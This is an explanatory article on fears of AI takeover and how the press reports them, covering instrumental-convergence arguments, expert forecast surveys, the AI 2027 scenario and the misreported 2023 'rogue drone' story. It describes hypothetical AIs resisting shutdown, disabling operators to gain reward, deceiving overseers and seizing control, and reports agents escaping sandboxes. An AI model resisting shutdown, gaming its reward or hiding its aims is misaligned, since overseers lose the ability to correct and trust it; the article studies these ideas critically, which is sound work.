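# Fears of an AI takeover by 2050 and how the press reports them

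## What a takeover story claims and where it comes from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over decisions that people now make, against people's wishes. Playwrights and film-makers have used the idea for a century, and some AI researchers think a version of it could happen. The press most often presents it as an AI rebellion, in which machines knowingly turn against their makers, and many of these stories give a date, such as 2030 or 2050.

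### Three headlines

*Experts claim AI will trick humans into creating 'superintelligent' robot army* (Moorhouse, 2025), an article on the British entertainment site LADbible, reports the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who oppose building superintelligent AI at all. The full headline ends with the army wiping out humanity, and it states without conditions that AI "will" do this. Yudkowsky's own claim, later in the article, is conditional. He warns that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Neither man mentions a robot in the remarks Moorhouse quotes, although the article carries a still credited to Paramount Pictures with a caption about the coming robot army.

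Tom's Hardware's headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, is more careful. It gives a probability, a period (the next ten years) and a source (a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic), and it asserts only that somebody holds this view. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) makes clear that the number is the researcher Evan Hubinger's personal estimate, but a reader who sees only "more than 10%" could easily take it for a measurement. The Week's headline, *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, is a question and so asserts nothing, but it still puts a year next to the word "apocalypse".

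Such headlines are evidence of how the press covers AI. They are no evidence about AI itself.

These stories also treat several distinct ideas as one. Human-level AI can do essentially every task as well as people can, although surveys and companies define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. An agent is an AI model that acts through software over many steps towards a goal, with little human direction. Companies already sell agents, which need not be superintelligent. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Extinction risk, the subject of the Tom's Hardware headline, is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. Extinction is different from a takeover because AI systems could in principle take control and leave everyone alive, and a person could use AI to kill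 on a huge scale without the AI controlling anything.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Researchers who study the press distinguish two effects that news coverage can have. Agenda-setting is its influence on which issues people think about. An issue that fills the news comes to seem important, whatever the content of individual stories. Framing is its influence on how people think about an issue. A frame is the choice of what to stress in a story, which suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done about it.

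The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), from Britain's national academy of sciences, uses climate change as an example. Given the same temperature record, people who treat climate change as a problem of technology tend to look to technical remedies such as geoengineering, while those who treat it as an environmental problem look to politics, economics and human behaviour.

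With AI too, the framing of a story affects who gets blamed and which remedy seems right. In July 2026, agents at the company OpenAI hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. If a reporter stresses that the agents got out, the story is about disobedient machines, and slower development seems to be the remedy. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. In his framing, the engineers are at fault and the remedy is better security.

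### Four assumptions

For a takeover story to be true, four conditions must all hold. The AI must be able to do what the story describes, have access to the systems involved, and have an aim that leads it to act that way. People must also be unable to stop it or undo the result. The table gives a hypothetical example of each condition.

| Assumption | A bank | A weapon | A computer network |
|---|---|---|---|
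| Ability | The AI can find and exploit flaws in payment software | The AI can choose targets and plan a strike | The AI can break into machines and copy itself onto them |
| Access | It holds credentials that move real money | The weapon obeys its commands with no person in between | It has a route from its own environment to the internet |
| Aim | Taking the money helps it complete its task | Firing, or ignoring an order to stop, helps it complete its task | More computers help it complete its task |
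| No remedy | Staff cannot freeze accounts or reverse transfers | The crew cannot cut the link or disarm the weapon | Administrators cannot disconnect machines and restore backups |

A story can be true and alarming even if only some of these assumptions hold. If a criminal directs an AI to rob a bank, the AI has the ability and access, but the aim is the criminal's, so this is theft. If an agent breaks into a network by itself and the owners shut it out within a week, the first three assumptions may hold, but the fourth fails. This is a serious security incident without the lasting control that defines a takeover. News reports tend to have good evidence for one assumption, usually ability, and leave readers to supply the others.

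### The story in fiction

Imagined machines with minds go back at least to the *Iliad*, where the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants who serve him faithfully. Stories about a creation that turns on its creator came much later. The Royal Society report treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model, although Frankenstein's creature is biological, and follows the theme to *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play that introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots are manufactured servants with no computer network to link them. They revolt, and they win because people have made so many of them and handed them the work. They slaughter most of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of how to make more of themselves.

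The idea spread beyond fiction. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) in mind, said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

Stories about a machine that takes over military networks began with the Cold War. Among the best-known films, the source is *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel. The United States gives a computer, Colossus, command of its nuclear missiles. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two join up and use the missiles to force humanity to obey. Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) is slightly earlier. In it, a telephone network becomes conscious and interferes with military systems. But *Colossus* has the full pattern of the later news stories. Those stories usually leave out that Colossus bears nobody any malice and prevents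 war, as its makers built it to do.

*WarGames* (1983) also connects a military computer to nuclear missiles, but the computer does not rebel. A teenager hacks into the Air Force machine, which cannot tell a simulated nuclear war from a real one. It comes close to launching the missiles and stops when it works out that neither side can win. *The Terminator* (1984) then combined the two older kinds of story. Its defence network, Skynet, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war, as Colossus might have done, and hunts the survivors with humanoid machines derived from Čapek's robots. In both *Colossus* and *The Terminator*, people connect the computer to the weapons themselves, so the plot does not have to explain how it gains access.

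The Royal Society report gives some mundane reasons why this version became the dominant one. Stories need conflict, and visual stories need bodies to show. Studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes. Journalists short of time use a familiar image, and in Britain the Terminator had become the usual one for articles on AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, for example, put the film into a headline about a survey that also asked Britons about driverless cars and household robots. Japanese fiction suggests that this pattern isn't inevitable, because it more often makes the intelligent machine a friend or a tool, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). That announcement, which accompanied the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese comics.

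### Power as a means to almost any goal

The scholarly argument for taking takeover seriously does not depend on AI being malicious or self-aware. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to, among other things, protect themselves, protect their goals from change, and acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted".

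Omohundro's favourite illustration, set out in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is a chess-playing robot. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to get more resources if they would improve its play, and to resist a new goal if it would mean less chess. Almost any simple goal gives the same result, apart from a few perverse ones such as turning itself off.

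*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the case for an AI takeover into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes preserving oneself, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's reasoning, and acquiring better technology and resources. Combining the theses gives the example of an AI that takes over computers so that it can calculate more digits of pi. People would be in danger because they might interfere or because they are made of matter the AI could use. The philosopher Gallow has pointed out that this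 argument is bold because Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligence's goals but not about how it would pursue them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, reduced the shutdown case to a few lines of mathematics in a 2019 exchange with LeCun, quoted in the online post *Fetch The Coffee!*. He imagines a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions to collect the most reward. The agent earns its only reward, say 1 point, by fetching coffee. A person may switch it off first, with probability *p*, but the agent has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it does not. Whenever *p* is above zero, the best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no hatred or survival instinct.

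The result is correct, but it depends on the model having no penalty for harming the person. With a penalty *c*, pressing the button yields 1 − *c* and is the better choice only when *c* is smaller than *p*. A designer who thinks of the penalty and sets it high enough has solved the toy problem. Real situations have many more harmful shortcuts, and Omohundro warns that simple fixes tend to produce the same behaviour in a more complicated form. He also writes that he has seen no evidence that designing safe goals is extremely hard.

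The coffee model also gives the agent its ability and access from the start, so it supports only the third of the four assumptions, the aim. Bostrom reasons mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence without serious rivals, and concedes that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for agents with weaker technology. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* accepts the conclusion but describes the earlier arguments for it as "primarily philosophical", and therefore sets out to build a formal model. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University research blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. That seems right for a chess program, which has no move that could prevent its shutdown, but the objection is weaker for agents whose possible actions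 include running commands on the computers that host them.

### The sceptics' answer

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has rejected takeover fears for years. He made his fullest argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to dominate. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and it doesn't create a wish to rule any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but form no clear dominance hierarchies. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved one, whereas AI systems did not evolve and have no such instinct unless someone builds it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same point in Edge's *What Do You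 Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something."

This argument is a persuasive answer to *The Terminator*, but it does not answer Bostrom, because he agrees with it. He too argues, in his orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not bring any particular desire, and he opens his paper with a warning against reading human motives into machines. The two sides disagree about whether an AI with a harmless goal would end up seeking power as a means to it. LeCun and Zador reply, in effect, that people set the goals and can set safe ones. This is a claim about engineering, which the example of elephants cannot settle. LeCun's remark that OpenAI's agents did what people had asked of them does not settle it either, since Omohundro was concerned with the harm an obedient system could do if its task were badly chosen.

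More recently, LeCun has used other arguments. Park (2026), in the Korean-language *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he called AI conquest of the world science fiction. He argued that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will appear suddenly. He thus disputes the ability assumption and, by implication, the assumption that people could not respond in time. He made an exception for mathematics and software development, where he grants that AI does more than reproduce existing knowledge. The exception for software matters because takeover stories about computer networks depend on that ability.

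### What the British public made of it in 2018 and 2019

The Royal Society report is based on four workshops that the society and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held in 2017 and 2018, with more than 150 participants. Participants concluded that English-language accounts of AI swing between utopia and disaster and focus on humanoid robots. They worried in part that stories about implausible robots could draw attention away from duller problems such as biased decisions, privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. The report summarizes expert discussion and includes no measurements of opinion. Its contributors thought at the time that human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all.

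For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. They showed eight short statements about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, to those who had heard of it. Of these people, 44% knew the fearful statement labelled "Uprising". On a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, 45% placed themselves at the concerned end and 7% at the excited end. About 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% unlikely. More people knew the statement about over-reliance on machines and the replacement of humans in jobs and relationships (55%), and more were concerned by it (51%).

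The label is stronger than the question, and respondents never saw the word "uprising". They read that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". A person can agree with that without expecting a revolt, so the 30% is a poor measure of belief in an AI rebellion. The survey also measured concern (whether people say they worry when asked) but not priority (whether they rank that worry above other issues).

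The survey gives only hints about where the fears came from. Asked to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of those who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues were surprised that people of lower social grade knew the "Uprising" idea less well (39%, against 47% in the higher grades), given how keenly the tabloids promote it. Social grade is only a rough guide to what someone reads, so this does not rule out the tabloids' influence. The unease persisted after chatbots came into wide use, when the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey still found "scary" among the words that people commonly chose for AI.

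## How "by 2050" entered the headlines

Mid-century dates for AI come mostly from surveys in which researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive. News stories often present these dates as estimates of the year of an AI takeover, which the researchers were not asked to estimate.

### Surveys of AI researchers

One early source of the figure 2050 is a poll that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. The groups were people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, another name for human-level AI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. A short version of the paper came out in 2014.

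To avoid loaded terms, Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median year for 50% was 2040 across all the groups and 2050 among the most-cited authors, so Müller and Bostrom reported an even chance "around 2040-2050". Some respondents doubted that such a machine would ever exist, and 28 ticked "never" for the 90% mark.

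Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest and most enthusiastic group came from the AGI conferences. Including this group affects the answers about danger more than those about the date. Its median year for an even chance of human-level AI was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, but its members put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 24% on average, three times the most-cited authors' 8%.

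Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led a larger series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and drew 352 replies. It defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a related survey from 2019 with altered wording. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused the questions from the first survey, run in 2016, and drew 738 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which widened the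 pool to six publication venues and drew 2,778 replies.

| Survey | Taken in | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2060 | 2% (median, similar question) |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2059 | 5% (median) |
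| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2047 | 5% (median) |

Grace wrote in October 2025 that she had also run a 2024 survey, whose results were still to come.

These dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the year for a given probability, and their answers put the 50% chance 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability for a given year, and their answers put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Another subset was asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two questions are logically nearly equivalent, yet the date for occupations came out at 2116. That 69-year gap is far larger than the 14 years by which the forecast moved between 2016 and 2023.

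Only 15% to 21% of the authors contacted for the Grace surveys replied, and critics suspect that worried researchers reply more often. Grace answers in *FAQ* that the invitations did not mention risk, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good defence of the figure as a measure of opinion, but it doesn't show that the opinion is accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts have no track record on this prediction, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are.

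The surveys reached the press. According to Grace, the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. AI Impacts lists the New York Times, The Economist, Vox, Bloomberg and Politico among the publications that cited the 2022 survey.

### From an arrival date to a takeover date

A headline such as "AI will take over by 2050" merges the arrival date of human-level AI, the chance of a very bad result, and the date of a machine takeover. The surveys contain a good deal of data on arrival dates, less on outcomes, and almost none on takeover dates.

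Respondents to the question about outcomes had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and then judge its effect on humanity "in the long run", with no deadline. Some respondents in 2023 also gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which comes close to a takeover. The median was 5%, or 10% for a version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause. Only one version had a time limit, "within the next 100 years", and its median was again 5%. None of these answers implies a takeover date of 2050. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within ten years is much higher than the typical reply.

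Views about timing and views about danger can also change independently. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected arrival of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, while 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and includes safety researchers from a fellowship.

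An example shows how much a headline can add. Suppose there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and, if it arrives, a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to be near the survey medians, and are not a forecast.

- Lower figure: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5%
- Higher figure: 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5%

The resulting probability is between 1 in 40 and 1 in 20. That is frightening if the catastrophe is everyone's death, but it is far too low to say that the catastrophe will happen.

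The 2.5% to 5% is the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050 and leads to catastrophe at some time, perhaps decades later. The chance of a takeover by 2050 is smaller. If half of the catastrophes came after 2050, for example, the figure would fall to between 1.25% and 2.5%. A takeover also requires AI itself to seize control, rather than people using AI to wage war or engineer a disease, and it requires people to fail to stop or reverse what happens.

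The estimate in the example could also be too low. An AI system might be able to take control without matching people at every task, so the danger could come before human-level AI does. The 5% to 10% figure might also be higher if human-level AI arrives early, because there would be less time to prepare.

### Dated headlines and what people said

Sometimes experts drop the probability themselves. The American outlet Blaze Media asked six people for the year in which they predicted AGI "with 50% confidence". Blanchard, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, answered that "AGI will arrive around 2050", which states an even chance as a certainty. In coverage of the 2023 survey, VentureBeat's headline *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* kept the probability, while PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reduced it to "could".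 Both headlines were limited to the arrival of such AI, but other stories went on to domination or extinction.

In July 2014 the physicist Louis Del Monte was promoting a book on AI. Gorton (2014), in *By 2045, humans might lose out to machines as 'top species'*, reported in the magazine Dazed that robots would be running the world in 30 years. Gorton quotes Del Monte as saying that the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, will come "in the time frame most experts predict", and that machines will be the top species from then on. So Del Monte took the date from other people and treated the loss of human control as automatic. He worried about what would follow if nobody limited how intelligent or interconnected machines become. He also expected most people to be cyborgs by the end of the century, which is hard to reconcile with extinction in 2045.

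In 2015, Trusted Reviews ran the headline *Robots could dominate humanity by 2025, says futurist*, but 2025 ended without that happening. The article was based on an interview with Ian Pearson, who said "I think it could happen in the next 10 years". He went on to describe this as the arrival of a computer that is conscious and smarter than a human being. He thought it was a matter of luck whether such a machine would want to take over, and he wanted to postpone strong AI until 2040 or 2045 to reduce the risk. According to a note under the article, the interview was part of a promotion for the home release of *Terminator Genisys*.

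The clearest mismatch between a headline and its article dates from January 2020. The full headline of MEAWW's *Turn off your phones* continues "Scientists predict humanity will be wiped out by 2050", but no scientist in the article predicts that. The article opens with the plot of a Dan Brown novel and says that superintelligence would arrive by 2050 according to "the most optimistic estimates". It then presents opinions on both sides, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that superintelligence will help to cure diseases.

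In February 2024, some headlines reported that humanity had "two years" left, based on an interview Eliezer Yudkowsky gave to Tom Lamont of the Guardian. Yudkowsky said our remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", then added, "Could be two years, could be 10." The two years ended in February 2026, but his range extends to 2034. Of the four people discussed here, only Yudkowsky is quoted putting a date on humanity's end, and he described it as a feeling and gave a wide range.

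### *AI 2027*

The most influential story of recent years with a date attached is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, developed it with Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from a 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as close to a reasonable history of the four years that followed.

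Kokotajlo and colleagues list trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI among their sources for the scenario. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to produce it, ran more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people, who played the parts of governments and companies and decided what each would do. Such an exercise can reveal plausible reactions that an author would not think of, but it cannot measure how likely they are. Kokotajlo acknowledged the uncertainty in his launch note, writing, "We are highly uncertain, of course".

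The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which decides to automate AI research first.

1. In 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's own research, and China begins to concentrate its computing power in order to catch up.
2. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Each side now fears that any delay will hand victory to the other.
3. In March 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any person, and runs huge numbers of copies.
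4. By September Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. Its training has rewarded success and the appearance of honesty, and it has ended up with aims of its own.
5. Researchers find evidence of this, somebody leaks it to the press, and a committee of officials and executives must choose whether to continue.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee continues. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims, and American leaders, afraid of losing to China, give the new system a growing role in government, the military and industry. That system makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two build a robot economy that no longer needs people. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, and OpenBrain builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a very small group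 of people holds enormous power.

Unlike most takeover stories, *AI 2027* deals with all four assumptions. The AI gains its ability through automated research, its access from politicians, and its aim from flawed training. By the time people want a remedy, it controls the factories and weapons. This detail makes the scenario easier to criticize. The dates depend mainly on how fast AI can improve AI, and slower progress would give people more time to notice Agent-4's aims. The ending depends on political choices that nobody can predict from trend lines.

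The press treated the year in the title of *AI 2027* as the year of the disaster. The Week asked whether 2027 would be "the year of the AI apocalypse", but in the scenario superintelligence emerges in 2027, and people die three years later in only one of the two endings. The same article also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thought there were almost certainly many years, if not decades, to prepare. He is right that it is written as fiction, but his own estimate is also a forecast and needs evidence just as the scenario's does.

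Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, not a firm prediction, and their median dates were somewhat later. In late 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and his group released a new model of AI progress. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported the revised outlook as autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034, and noted that the update did not try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity. The Guardian's headline said an AI expert had delayed the timeline for humanity's "possible destruction", again presenting a revised technology forecast as a date for catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) said this and other articles contained "substantial errors".

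The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then estimated that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. If that ratio held, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive 36 to 46 months after publication instead of 32, or between spring 2028 and early 2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The group's own model is more complicated, and its forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Marcus called the scenario fiction, but its predicted pace has held up well so far. That record does not confirm its separate claims about the theft, the misaligned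 Agent-4 and the takeover.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The year 2050 still appears in forecasts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers only non-physical work and sets a limit on cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

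"Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a misleading headline for this result. The panel's experts put an 80% chance on AGI arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance on it arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Under the same condition, they put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance on after 2065.

Company leaders have given much earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". Elon Musk had expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Both men sell AI, which is a reason to be cautious about their dates, though they also see unreleased models before outsiders do.

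People who follow AI closely also disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team, whose median forecast for AGI had been around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted the year's developments about equally well. Their recent accuracy therefore does not yet show which group is right. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the rest of the economy.

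Predicted dates have moved nearer partly because AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected. In spring 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

A second reason is that AI now helps to build AI, so forecasters who had assumed steady progress must allow for it to speed up. Public mood probably contributed too. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, but the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys and may have changed respondents' general sense of what was possible more than their view of any particular task.

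### What a missed date proves

When the date passes without a takeover, the dated claim is wrong, and anyone who made it confidently deserves less trust. The more confident the prediction was, the more its failure should lower our estimate of the underlying danger. Suppose, for illustration, that two hypotheses seem equally likely at the start, one that AI is dangerous and has a 20% chance of taking over in the next ten years, and the other that it has no chance at all. If ten years pass without a takeover, the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 50% to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44%. If the first hypothesis had given a 95% chance instead, its probability would fall to 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%.

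The fact that robots did not dominate by the end of 2025 therefore counts heavily against anyone who was sure they would, and only slightly against Pearson, who said they "could". It is even weaker evidence against Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, which contain no date. The lack of a date also makes those arguments harder to test, because a supporter can always move the expected date back. Testing them requires observing how AI systems behave when they have real abilities and access.

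## The military: the drone that was said to have killed its operator

In June 2023 news sites described a US Air Force test that had never taken place. They reported that a drone controlled by AI had attacked its own operator, who kept stopping it from hitting its targets.

### How a conference talk became a rogue drone

The story began at a conference on air and space warfare that the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of nearly 70 speakers. He had helped develop software that flies F-16 fighter jets.

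The society's published summary, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, put Hamilton's remarks under the subheading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to *The Terminator*. In this account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". Because training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred result, the drone treated each "no-go" as interference with its mission and attacked the operator in the simulation. The software developer Willison (2023) copied the passage to his blog on 1 June.

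The headline of *Skynet goes rogue*, on the Australian site Defence Connect, continues "AI drone attacks operator to achieve mission". It leaves out that the test was simulated, though the article's opening sentence mentions this. *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, on the American political site Daily Kos, goes further. "Frag" is American soldiers' slang for killing one's own officer, so the headline describes a mutiny.

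The Air Force soon denied the story, and the blog post *AI'll be back* (2023), on mjd.id.au, opened with the denial on 2 June. In an update to the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary, Hamilton described the drone scenario as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", he said, to see that the outcome was plausible. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

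The correction came quickly, but not every copy of the story included it. Willison added it beneath the quotation. Daily Kos reproduced Hamilton's words, but under a headline in which the drone still kills an officer. In June 2026, Defence Connect's article still opened with the Air Force's "own Terminator movie moment". Lifeboat Foundation's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of a later feature, says only that Hamilton "seemed to describe" such a simulation. These few examples don't show how many people read the story and never saw the correction.

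### The idea inside the story

Hamilton's thought experiment is a military version of Russell's coffee-fetching agent, which gains by disabling the person who might switch it off. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for anything else. It finds ten sites, but its operator forbids it to strike four of them. The drone scores 60 points if it obeys, but 100 if it disables the operator and then destroys all ten sites.

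As with the coffee-fetching agent, a large enough penalty for killing the operator would make obeying the better choice. But the drone could also destroy the radio mast that carries the operator's orders, and if the designer has set no penalty for that, the drone would again score 100.

A better fix is to give points only for strikes that the operator has approved. An operator who is dead or out of contact can't approve anything, so the drone no longer gains by killing the operator or cutting contact. But it now gains by getting more strikes approved, for example by sending pictures that make a doubtful target look certain. AI researchers call this problem a misspecified reward. The designer rewards something easy to measure, such as destroyed sites, instead of what people want, which is to destroy the right sites under human command.

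This is a sound warning, and the flaw in the reward is clear without building the drone. But the argument depends on assumptions that a real system might not meet. The drone must be able to fire without a "go", because killing the operator achieves nothing if the weapon physically cannot leave its rack until the operator releases it. For a drone to learn the trick in training, the simulator must also let it hit the operator and must keep awarding points afterwards. A thought experiment cannot show whether any air force has built such a system, or how often a trained system would find the loophole. The story was evidence only that an Air Force officer took the problem seriously.

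### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026 a simulation that had actually been run produced similar headlines. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) against one another in a nuclear crisis game. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

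A turn went as follows.

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do.
2. It announced an intention, which could be a bluff, and separately chose an action from 30 options. These ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.
3. The game revealed both actions at once. The side that had escalated further gained territory, in proportion to the difference.

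A large enough lead in territory won the game outright. Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme.

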